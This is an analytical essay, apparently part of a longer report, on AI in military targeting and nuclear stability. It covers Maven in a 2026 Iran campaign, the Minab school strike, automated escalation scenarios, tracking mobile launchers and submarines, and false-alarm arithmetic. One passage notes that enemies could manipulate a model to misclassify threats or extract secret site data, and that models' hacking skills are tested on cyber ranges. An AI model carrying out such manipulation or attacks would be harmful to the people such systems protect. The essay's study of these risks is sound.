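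People still give the approval, at least formally. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, says that people will always make the final decision to shoot, and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. But Probasco reports that army leaders hope units will eventually make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Khlaaf expects people under such pressure to approve whatever the software recommends. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also warns that as these tools become routine, armed forces may give up human consideration to gain speed.

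AI does little to shorten the strike itself. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly the speed of an airliner, so it takes about an hour to reach a target 900 kilometres away, no matter how quickly an officer chose the target.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven can process damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. The list will repeat old mistakes if nobody looks for them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, considers this risk more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

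The steps that AI cannot shorten limit the overall gain. Suppose an attack takes ten hours: eight for finding the target and planning, and two for approval, flight and assessment. If AI did the first part 50 times faster, it would take about ten minutes, but the whole attack would still take more than two hours, making it less than five times as fast. AI makes more difference to the number of attacks a force can prepare at once, because software can work on thousands of targets while the aircraft are in the air.

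### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026).

Senior officials said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. The Washington Post reported that it suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. Press reports also say that Maven used Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, and automatically assessed the legal grounds for strikes. The Pentagon has since moved to drop Anthropic, which refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully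 autonomous weapons.

It is much harder to tell how much faster AI made the campaign. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, but gives no calculation. It also cites an anonymous official's claim that language models make targeting another five times faster. In remarks broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, these figures from the company that sells the system imply a more than thousandfold gain in targets planned per person per week.

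*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by the Los Angeles Times, contains a more modest claim. Unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

None of these claims separates the effect of AI from the effect of long preparation. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the United States had compiled its list of Iranian targets over decades. Many of the first day's targets were probably fixed sites that analysts had chosen long before the war.

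The 2026 campaign probably fell short of being AI-directed because, according to public accounts, officers were still approving targets. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it, Task & Purpose reported. If Maven determined how many targets reached the officers each day, it had some control over the pace of the campaign.

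### Civilian deaths and the school in Minab

Iranian officials are the main source for the war's overall toll, and their figures conflict. *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, gives an official's combined total for the wars of June 2025 and 2026. According to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, Al Jazeera had a day earlier put the number of children and adolescents killed in the two wars at 428, at least 383 of them since 28 February. The killing continued long after the opening weeks. *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026) reports Iran's count of 18 dead in one night of American strikes in early September, four of them at a wedding. These figures cannot show how many deaths resulted from the use of AI.

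The most closely examined case is the school in Minab, in southern Iran, which two Tomahawk missiles destroyed on the first day. A local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, while other counts exceed 170. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that this attack and another in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not published its own findings in late November. Much of the public account of AI's role therefore rests on unnamed sources.

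The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and American targeting data still classified it that way. Satellite images showed that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. One analyst reportedly noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

The officials in the Los Angeles Times account said some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. They also blamed the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first day, which left less time to check targets, and cuts that reduced the command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

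Albergotti's sources, also mostly unnamed, blame people for the mistake and think AI might have prevented it, since software can compare old and new satellite images or find a school's public listing. Both accounts could be true. The error was in the data before Maven processed it, but it is unclear whether officers looked less carefully because they trusted the software. The evidence does not justify attributing the deaths to AI.

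AI played a more direct part in a 2019 attack in Barisha, Syria, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, the survivor, said that he and the two other men inside were farm workers on their way home. The other two died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

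### What still slows a campaign

Better identification could prevent some mistaken strikes. After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. Shabibi, however, found no evidence that early versions of Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. That finding weakens the claim but does not disprove it, because the military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven. Lewis says that armed forces do not get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

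Faster planning also does not produce more missiles or shorten aircraft repairs. The number of targets fell from over 1,000 on the first day to a few hundred a day, as one would expect when crews have to rest and supplies have to arrive, although the public figures do not show which limit mattered most. By July, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios, Cooper had told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

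Political approval can also slow a campaign while leaders debate whether to start or widen a war. But the need for this approval did not protect the school in Minab, where political pressure shortened the checks.

These limits matter most in a campaign that lasts for weeks. They would do much less to slow the first ten minutes of a clash between two forces already armed and within range of each other.

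### When two automated forces meet

Navies have a strong reason to automate their warships' defences, because a crew may have less than a minute between spotting a low-flying supersonic missile and its impact. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* examines how AI could help with each step of a naval defence, from finding a threat to assessing the result. These defensive steps become a problem when an opponent's automated system treats them as preparations for an attack.

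Here is how a hypothetical exchange between two countries, North and South, might go.

1. At the start, an unmanned Southern patrol boat swerves to avoid a fishing net and heads towards a Northern frigate. The frigate's software classifies the turn as an attack.
2. Ten seconds later, under its standing rules, the frigate points its fire-control radar at the boat. South's network treats this as a sign that the frigate is about to shoot, and a station on shore starts jamming the radar.
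3. After 40 seconds, the jamming has also cut the frigate's link to headquarters. North's rules allow a threatened ship that has lost contact to attack the source of the jamming, so the frigate fires a missile at the station.
4. After two and a half minutes, the missile kills the station's crew. South's planning software matches the radar and the missile to the opening of a large attack, and recommends destroying the command post that directs North's ships.
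5. A Southern officer has two minutes to decide. The screen shows two hostile acts by North and no fishing net. The officer approves.
6. Ten minutes after the swerve, Southern missiles destroy the command post. North's defence minister is still hearing about the patrol boat.

The only malfunction was the frigate's misreading of the turn, and a person approved the most serious step. This is mainly inadvertent escalation, because each side acted on rules it had chosen without foreseeing how the other's systems would respond. If the command post also passed orders to North's nuclear forces, its loss could make North's government fear for those forces too.

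How far an exchange between AI systems escalates depends on how strong each reply is compared with the last and how many replies occur before someone stops it. Suppose the systems reply every 30 seconds and commanders need ten minutes to understand the situation and intervene. That allows 20 replies. If each is 20 per cent stronger than the one before, the last is about 38 times as strong as the original act. If each is 10 per cent weaker, the last is about an eighth as strong. Human staffs that took half an hour over each reply would receive the order to stop before sending the first one.

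Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when the rules call for replies stronger than the attack. Planners could write rules that limit a reply to the scale of the attack, but a system might still overestimate that scale, and commanders may want stronger replies to deter attacks.

No war is publicly known to have started this way. People have made the first mistake in the sequence without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. About two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Even a terrible misreading need not set off a spiral of escalation if the other government has time to decide what to do.

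### How well the flash crash fits

People who worry about such a spiral sometimes call it a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share indices, already down that afternoon, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

The joint report by the two American market regulators traced the fall largely to an automated program selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value followed a share index. The program set its rate of selling by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Others have disputed how much that one program was to blame.

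This case resembles the naval exchange in how the separate systems interact. Each firm could test its own software, but not how it would behave alongside rivals' secret programs. Armed forces have the same problem, and they guard their secrets more closely than firms do.

The crash ended after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange could impose this pause because all trading in that contract went through its system. Other exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at absurd prices. In a war, nobody controls both sides' weapons, and nobody can reverse a strike that has killed people. A navy that paused its weapons could lose ships if its opponent did not do the same.

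Other differences make war less prone to a sudden spiral. During the crash, many trading programs shut themselves off, which left fewer buyers and deepened the fall. In a military exchange, a system that stops shooting removes the other side's reason to fire back. Missiles also take minutes or hours to arrive, while trades take a fraction of a second. However, jamming and cyberattacks can happen almost as fast as trades, and they can cut off the commanders who would have to call a halt.

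## Whether AI can destroy a retaliatory force

To disarm a nuclear-armed state, an attacker has to find all of its missile silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines, and keep track of the ones that move. The attacker's weapons then have to arrive almost together, because the defender can fire any missile that survives the first few minutes. The attacker would also try to cut the links between the defender's leaders and their forces, so that the leaders can't order the surviving missiles to launch. AI might help with all of this, but even a small error could leave the defender able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

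### The argument that weapons can no longer hide

The best-known argument that such an attack is becoming possible predates today's AI. In 2017 the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* that computers were undermining the ways states protect their nuclear weapons. They do this by putting the weapons in reinforced silos, moving and hiding them, or building more than an enemy can destroy.

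Better accuracy has made silos less safe. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo; Lieber and Press put the figure for 2017 at about 90 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who aimed one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave 20 intact on average. Aiming two at each would leave two silos intact on average, provided that one warhead's failure did not make the next one's more likely.

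Extra warheads do not help against a launcher that has driven away, so hiding now matters more. Lieber and Press admitted that finding mobile weapons was still "a major challenge", but thought that better satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing were making it easier. They also pointed out that during parts of the Cold War the United States had trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

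AI would mainly help an attacker use more data. Horowitz writes that on land, drones could watch continuously for mobile launchers while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence fast enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors across narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines passing through. Software could also calculate where to search. Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme, set out to train algorithms to track submarines better than people do.

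Sethi considers combining sources one of AI's main contributions. It matters because each clue is weak by itself. If one large truck in a thousand is a missile launcher, and a certain radio signal is ten times as common near launchers as near other trucks, detecting the signal raises the chance that a truck is a launcher to only about 1 per cent. Three such clues, if independent, raise it to about 50 per cent, and four to about 91 per cent. Software could run this check on every truck its sensors pick up, a task too large for human analysts. However, a good decoy would produce all four clues.

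### An attack on 50 launchers

Even a very good tracking system may not enable an attacker to destroy an entire retaliatory force. If an attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each of a country's 50 mobile launchers, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying them all is p⁵⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 50 |
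|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% |

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher will therefore almost never destroy the whole force. Even 90 per cent is hard to reach, because the attacker must find, track and hit each launcher. If each step has a 97 per cent chance of success, p is only 91 per cent.

The defender can also build more launchers. With 100 of them, the chance of destroying them all at p = 0.99 falls from 60 to 37 per cent. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, and warned of arms races for this reason.

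The results are very different if the launchers share a weakness. Suppose the tracking system works perfectly nine times in ten and otherwise fails altogether, perhaps because the defender has introduced camouflage that the software has never seen. The attacker still has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any given launcher, and five of the 50 still survive on average. But it now has a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 50 and a 10 per cent chance of destroying none. Shared errors make both complete success and complete failure more likely, and the attacker cannot measure the risk of complete failure in advance because it cannot rehearse against the defender's wartime behaviour. Using one AI model to read every image, instead of a hundred analysts who would make different mistakes, increases that risk.

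Decoys exploit this weakness and also use up weapons. An attacker with 100 missiles, each with a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, could fire two at each of 50 launchers. Two missiles have a 91 per cent chance of destroying a launcher, so four or five launchers would survive on average. If the defender added 50 decoys that the software could not distinguish from real launchers, the attacker would have only one missile for each apparent launcher, and an average of 15 real ones would survive.

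One surviving missile may be enough to deter an attack. In the smallest India-Pakistan war that Xia and colleagues modelled, each warhead directly killed about 270,000 people on average, and few political aims would be worth that. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, describes an "optimistic" school that holds that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. Sethi similarly argues that deterrence survives because no attacker can be certain of preventing retaliation.

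This reasoning is strongest in peacetime. A leader convinced that the enemy is about to attack may see a choice between suffering one nuclear explosion and suffering fifty. AI-aided counterforce could then greatly lower the B/A threshold for a first strike, even if the leader expected one missile to get through.

### Launchers that move

Horowitz explains that an attacker must track launchers all over a large country at the same time, pass their positions to its forces, fire, and wait for the weapons to arrive. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its starting point by the end of a half-hour missile flight, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. With a ten-minute delay, the area would be about 140 square kilometres. AI does not shorten the flight, so the attacker would need weapons that were already close by or could search for the launcher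 on arrival.

The 1991 Gulf War gives some idea of how hard it is to destroy mobile launchers. The coalition fighting Iraq diverted hundreds of sorties to hunt for mobile Scud missiles, which carried conventional warheads, an effort that Breaking Defense called "largely fruitless". Lieber and Press agreed that the hunt had gone badly, but thought the United States had since become much better equipped for such a hunt.

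The 2026 campaign against Iran tested some of that newer equipment, along with Maven. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that after five weeks of strikes, American intelligence estimated that roughly half of Iran's missile launchers were intact. That estimate may have included some launchers trapped underground. Israeli officials excluded buried systems and put the share still operational at about 25 per cent, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*.

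Reports from May were less favourable to the attackers. Israel National News' *Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (2026) cited an American estimate that Iran still had about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) said that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

These estimates come from leaks and second-hand reports, and they do not all count the same things. But even by the lowest estimate, a quarter of the launchers still worked after weeks of attack, and a disarming strike would have to succeed in minutes. The attackers in Iran used conventional weapons and had many other targets. A nuclear attacker could collapse tunnels and destroy launchers over a wider area, but Russia and China have more territory to hide in and stronger air defences than Iran.

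### Submarines

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) concludes that American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines are likely to remain a reliable means of retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they tend to stay near home in "bastions", areas of sea where ships, aircraft and attack submarines protect them.

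Software that listens for submarines must trade missed submarines against false alarms. Suppose a listening network picks up 10 submarines and 10,000 other things, such as whales and fishing boats. If it recognises 90 per cent of the submarines and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the rest, it reports 9 submarines and 100 false alarms. A stricter setting might cut the false alarms to 10 but recognise only 6 submarines. AI can improve this trade-off but cannot remove it, and the defender can make it worse with jamming and decoys. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide with each other, and Stefanick finds that submarines have been getting quieter faster than listening equipment has improved.

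An underwater drone that found a submarine would have trouble reporting it, because radio waves barely travel through seawater. The drone would also have to be quiet and have enough power to keep up with its target for weeks. Horowitz thinks that monitoring even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

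The defender can use the same technology, and may benefit more from it. Stefanick points out that a navy can install and maintain sensors near its own coast much more easily than across a distant ocean. AI that recognises a faint engine noise could therefore warn a missile submarine of an approaching hunter long before it could help anyone track a whole enemy fleet. The number of US attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific that could do the hunting also fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

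In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for treating American missile submarines as vulnerable. Lieber and Press's Cold War evidence was indeed about Soviet submarines, which were much easier to follow.

*The end of MAD?* (2025), by the MIT political scientist Charles Glaser, introduces a set of studies on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence. Together, the studies suggest that the United States' prospects of limiting the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war are "poor and declining". If the country with the best sensors cannot limit the damage from a nuclear war with a major power, AI is unlikely to give anyone a safe first strike against one soon.

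In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects large and varied nuclear forces to remain relatively secure but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

### Cyber attack on command networks

An attacker that cannot find every missile might try to block the order to fire them. AI could help by finding software flaws in the command network and adapting the attack as defenders respond. AI in the defender's own systems would also create new targets. SIPRI warns that an enemy could manipulate a model so that it misclassifies a threat, or extract secret data from it that reveals where important sites are. Sethi adds deepfakes, such as a false video of a leader making a nuclear threat, and quantum computers that could break the encryption on launch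 codes, though quantum computing is separate from AI.

AI developers and government institutes test the hacking skills of the most capable AI models on practice networks called cyber ranges. A model that takes over a range has shown that it can attack the kind of system the range imitates, often a company's office network. A nuclear command network is likely to be a much harder target. Its designers try to leave no route in from the internet, parts of it use specialised equipment whose details are secret, and its operators watch for intruders. Cyber ranges often have weaker defences or none, and a model can fail there many times without consequences.

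A first strike must also meet a higher standard of success than an attack in an evaluation. Evaluators may reasonably worry about a model that takes over a practice network in three attempts out of ten, but a government planning a first strike needs the attack to work the first time, at the chosen minute, and needs to know that it has worked. The attack must also block every channel that could carry an order to retaliate. If the defender has four independent channels and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all four is only 66 per cent. Blocking them all might still not prevent retaliation if the defender had authorised its commanders in advance to fire or had set up automatic retaliation.

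Success on a test range is therefore weak evidence that AI could block a nuclear order. But even a failed cyber attack can be dangerous. Operators who find an intruder in a command network may be unable to tell whether it is spying or preparing to shut the network down, and during a crisis they might assume a shutdown is coming. Sethi thinks that merely suspecting an enemy of planning to interfere with these networks can increase the risk of escalation. She recommends keeping launch systems physically disconnected from the AI tools that support decisions, but other states could not verify that a government had done this.

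### Conventional strikes on nuclear systems

A government might fear a disarming strike even if its enemy planned only a conventional war, because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. Strategists call this entanglement. SIPRI gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A country that disabled such a satellite to protect its conventional missiles, or destroyed an Iskander to protect its troops, might appear to be attacking the other side's nuclear forces. If the victim escalated in response, this would be inadvertent escalation.

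AI could make these mistakes more frequent by increasing the number of targets a force can attack in a day. A list of 1,000 targets, about as many as on the first day in Iran, could include ten sites that also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, and targeting software might not flag them unless someone had recorded their second role. The school in Minab shows how long an outdated entry can stay in a targeting database.

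The problem also arises at sea, where a navy hunting Chinese attack submarines might come across missile submarines in the same waters. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warned that non-nuclear forces, including unmanned ones, could threaten China's missile submarines during a crisis and pressure Beijing to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. If it did, China's rivals might hunt the submarines harder. A study that Stefanick quotes suggests that the United States might limit its operations against these submarines, even if doing so somewhat reduced its conventional advantage.

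In its war with Russia, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bases for nuclear-capable bombers and an early-warning radar, according to SIPRI. Russia put more emphasis on air attacks against it, including those by drones, when it revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024, but it has not responded to the strikes with nuclear weapons. Strikes on entangled systems therefore do not always lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had little reason to see the strikes as the start of a nuclear attack. They would have more reason to fear one if the United States carried out the same strikes.

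### How confidence affects the risks states take

Horowitz reasons that states confident of their second strike will take fewer risks with AI. He suggests this may be why senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about putting AI in the core of their nuclear forces. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21.

Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might feel vulnerable enough to be tempted by automation. An unmanned submarine or aircraft with nuclear weapons could stay on patrol for months, which might make a small arsenal harder to destroy. But the craft would have no crew on board to correct an error. Dictators may also want to automate because a machine cannot refuse an order or join a coup.

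Russia does not fit this thesis well. Its arsenal is among the largest in the world and SIPRI expects large arsenals to remain relatively secure, yet Russia has announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone (outside experts disagree about how close it is to deployment). Horowitz's explanation is that Russia feels weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so depends more on its nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but it means a secure second strike may not be enough to make a state cautious. It also makes the thesis harder to test, because almost any risky project could be read as a sign of insecurity. A fair test would have to judge a state's confidence by something other than its choices about AI.

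Insecure states can also respond by enlarging their nuclear arsenals. SIPRI thinks China is expanding its arsenal partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons. Horowitz's reasoning implies that a government may take fewer risks with AI if a larger arsenal makes it more confident. Lieber and Press likewise warn that cutting nuclear arsenals could be destabilising while the means of attacking them improve. But new missiles can frighten a rival, which may then build more of its own or take the risks with AI that the first state has avoided.

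All of these choices depend on what governments believe about their own vulnerability. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology more in its early years than its performance justifies. In a crisis, an attacker that overrates its tracking software might take chances, and a defender that overrates the attacker's software might panic. Sethi quotes a RAND report's warning that AI could destabilise a crisis if it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty".

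In the 50-launcher example, suppose the attacker's true chance of destroying each launcher is 0.90 but the defender believes it is 0.99. The defender then thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of losing every launcher, when the true figure is 0.5 per cent. It might put its missiles on higher alert, or fire them early in a crisis, because of a capability the attacker does not have. The attacker would find it hard to correct the mistake, since it would have to reveal how its tracking system works, and the defender might not believe the explanation.

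## Less time to judge a warning of attack

A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground can launch on warning, firing once its sensors report incoming missiles, instead of striking first. This at least requires some evidence of an attack, but it gives leaders only minutes to judge whether the evidence is sound. AI could change both how much time they have and how good the evidence is.

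### From the sensor to the president

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by a former American missile launch officer, gives timings for the American response to a Russian missile attack. The right-hand column below lists possible uses of AI, some of which are in development.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines | Compare the heat with that of known missiles, flag faulty sensors |
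| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Combine satellite data with other intelligence |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers | Summarise the evidence |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president | Compare possible responses and their casualties |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight | Separate missiles from satellites and debris |
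| 10–17 | The president decides | Recommend a response |
| 17–22 | The Pentagon confirms the president's identity and sends the order, and launch crews authenticate it | Very little |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos | Very little |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | Nothing |

In Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, says the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. Advisers may not be there to help, since Blair says they have sometimes failed to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real alerts.

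Some attacks would leave even less time. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a missile from the other side of the world takes 30 minutes to reach the United States, but one from a submarine nearby takes 15. On Blair's timeline, the submarine's warheads would land before the president's time to decide ran out. Russian leaders may have the least time. Postol (2022), a physicist who studies missile warning, estimated that their radars would give them seven or eight minutes' notice of American submarine missiles, a quarter to a third of the warning American leaders would have.

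The American system guards against false alarms mainly by looking for two kinds of evidence, heat detected from space and echoes on ground radar. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes the procedure from a 2011 military document that newer rules may have replaced. Staff must first pick out a launch from background noise such as solar glare, then work out whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies, and then tell the command centres. According to the document, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but can never reduce it to zero.

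American commanders accept more false reports of short-range missiles fired at troops in a war zone in exchange for faster warnings. An operator must normally press the release button twice to send such a warning, but in a crisis the site commander can allow a single press. The satellites used for these warnings also feed the warning system for nuclear attack on the United States, so Hayes thinks a fault in them could affect both kinds of warning.

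AI is already close to the process of judging a warning of attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using each object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon has since announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Both accounts can be true because nuclear command systems have no clear boundary. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of these systems, and many others supply them with information. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know when AI has shaped what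 they are told.

### What Petrov knew in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the early-warning bunker south of Moscow that received the alarm.

The false alarm came at a tense time. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and NATO was preparing a military exercise (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Earlier that month, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

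Petrov decided that the alarm was false because the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, ground radars showed no missiles, and five missiles were too few for a real attack, according to RFE/RL and Physics Today. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," he told The Washington Post, as quoted by the National Security Archive. Accounts differ on whether he reported a malfunction or simply did not pass on the warning. He could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should already have landed. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

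The alarm relied on satellite data alone, whereas Petrov also considered what a real attack would look like and how far he could trust the equipment. The political news, if anything, made an attack more plausible. His assumption that a real attack would involve many more than five missiles could also have been wrong, since an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at Moscow's leaders and command links.

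Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate the danger, because at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the warning before Soviet leaders acted on it. They could also have noticed that the radars showed nothing, though they would have had fewer minutes to judge the warning.

### How often an alarm is real

Nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very accurate warning sensor, like the submarine-listening network described earlier, could be false. The following numbers are illustrative because governments do not publish the real ones.

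Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of occasions when there is no attack. Before the alarm, leaders put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000. On that estimate, a million such occasions would include 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real.

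The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is

chance that an alarm is real = dq / (dq + f(1 − q)),

where q is the chance of an attack before the alarm, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With d at 99 per cent, it gives these results:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
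| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

The second row shows why the same alarm is more worrying in a crisis. The third row shows what AI might achieve by making false alarms a hundred times rarer.

A leader who will fire only if the chance of an attack is above 80 per cent, the first threshold in the earlier B/A example, would ignore the old sensor in both of the first two rows but act on the new one. With the new sensor, over a million occasions, the leader would respond to 99 real attacks and also fire at an innocent country about ten times. With the old sensor, the leader would never have launched by mistake, because they would never have acted on an alarm. The better sensor therefore makes a mistaken launch more likely unless the leader also demands stronger evidence.

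Adding a second sensor can help more than improving the first. If a radar had the same error rates as the old satellite sensor, and its false alarms were independent of the satellite's, both sensors would report 98 of the 100 real attacks, and both would raise a false alarm at the same time only about once. A double alarm would be real 99 per cent of the time. But if one in ten of the satellite's false alarms also appeared on the radar, perhaps because the same AI model interpreted the data from both, there would be about 100 false double alarms, and a double alarm would be real only about half the time. Combining every source in one program can therefore remove the protection that separate sources provide.

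Petrov's reasoning fits the same arithmetic. In the crisis case, an alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real. If only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms look that small, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If the radars would miss only one real attack in 20, and they detect nothing, the chance falls further, to about 0.2 per cent. A computer could do this calculation, but only if its designers had thought of these clues and had reasonable estimates for them.

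### Data that nobody has

Engineers cannot train a warning system on past nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none. Horowitz concludes that they would have to use simulated data, which makes errors more likely. Software can learn what a missile's engine looks like from satellite recordings of many real rocket launches and missile tests, but there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack or of how sensors would behave during one.

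Records of crises also have gaps. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, points out that governments may still be keeping many close calls secret, so a model trained on the public cases could be biased without its users realising it. The *Introduction* to the roundtable that included Horowitz's article adds that models trained on secret data might reach different conclusions from those trained on public data.

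Testing cannot fully make up for this. To be 95 per cent confident that a system's false-alarm rate was below 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a false alarm. They could perhaps collect that many in peacetime, but they would learn little about the rate in a war in which the enemy was jamming sensors and firing conventional missiles. If the rate rose to 1 in 1,000 under those conditions, a leader relying on the peacetime rate could believe an alarm was 91 per cent likely to be real when the true probability was 9 per cent.

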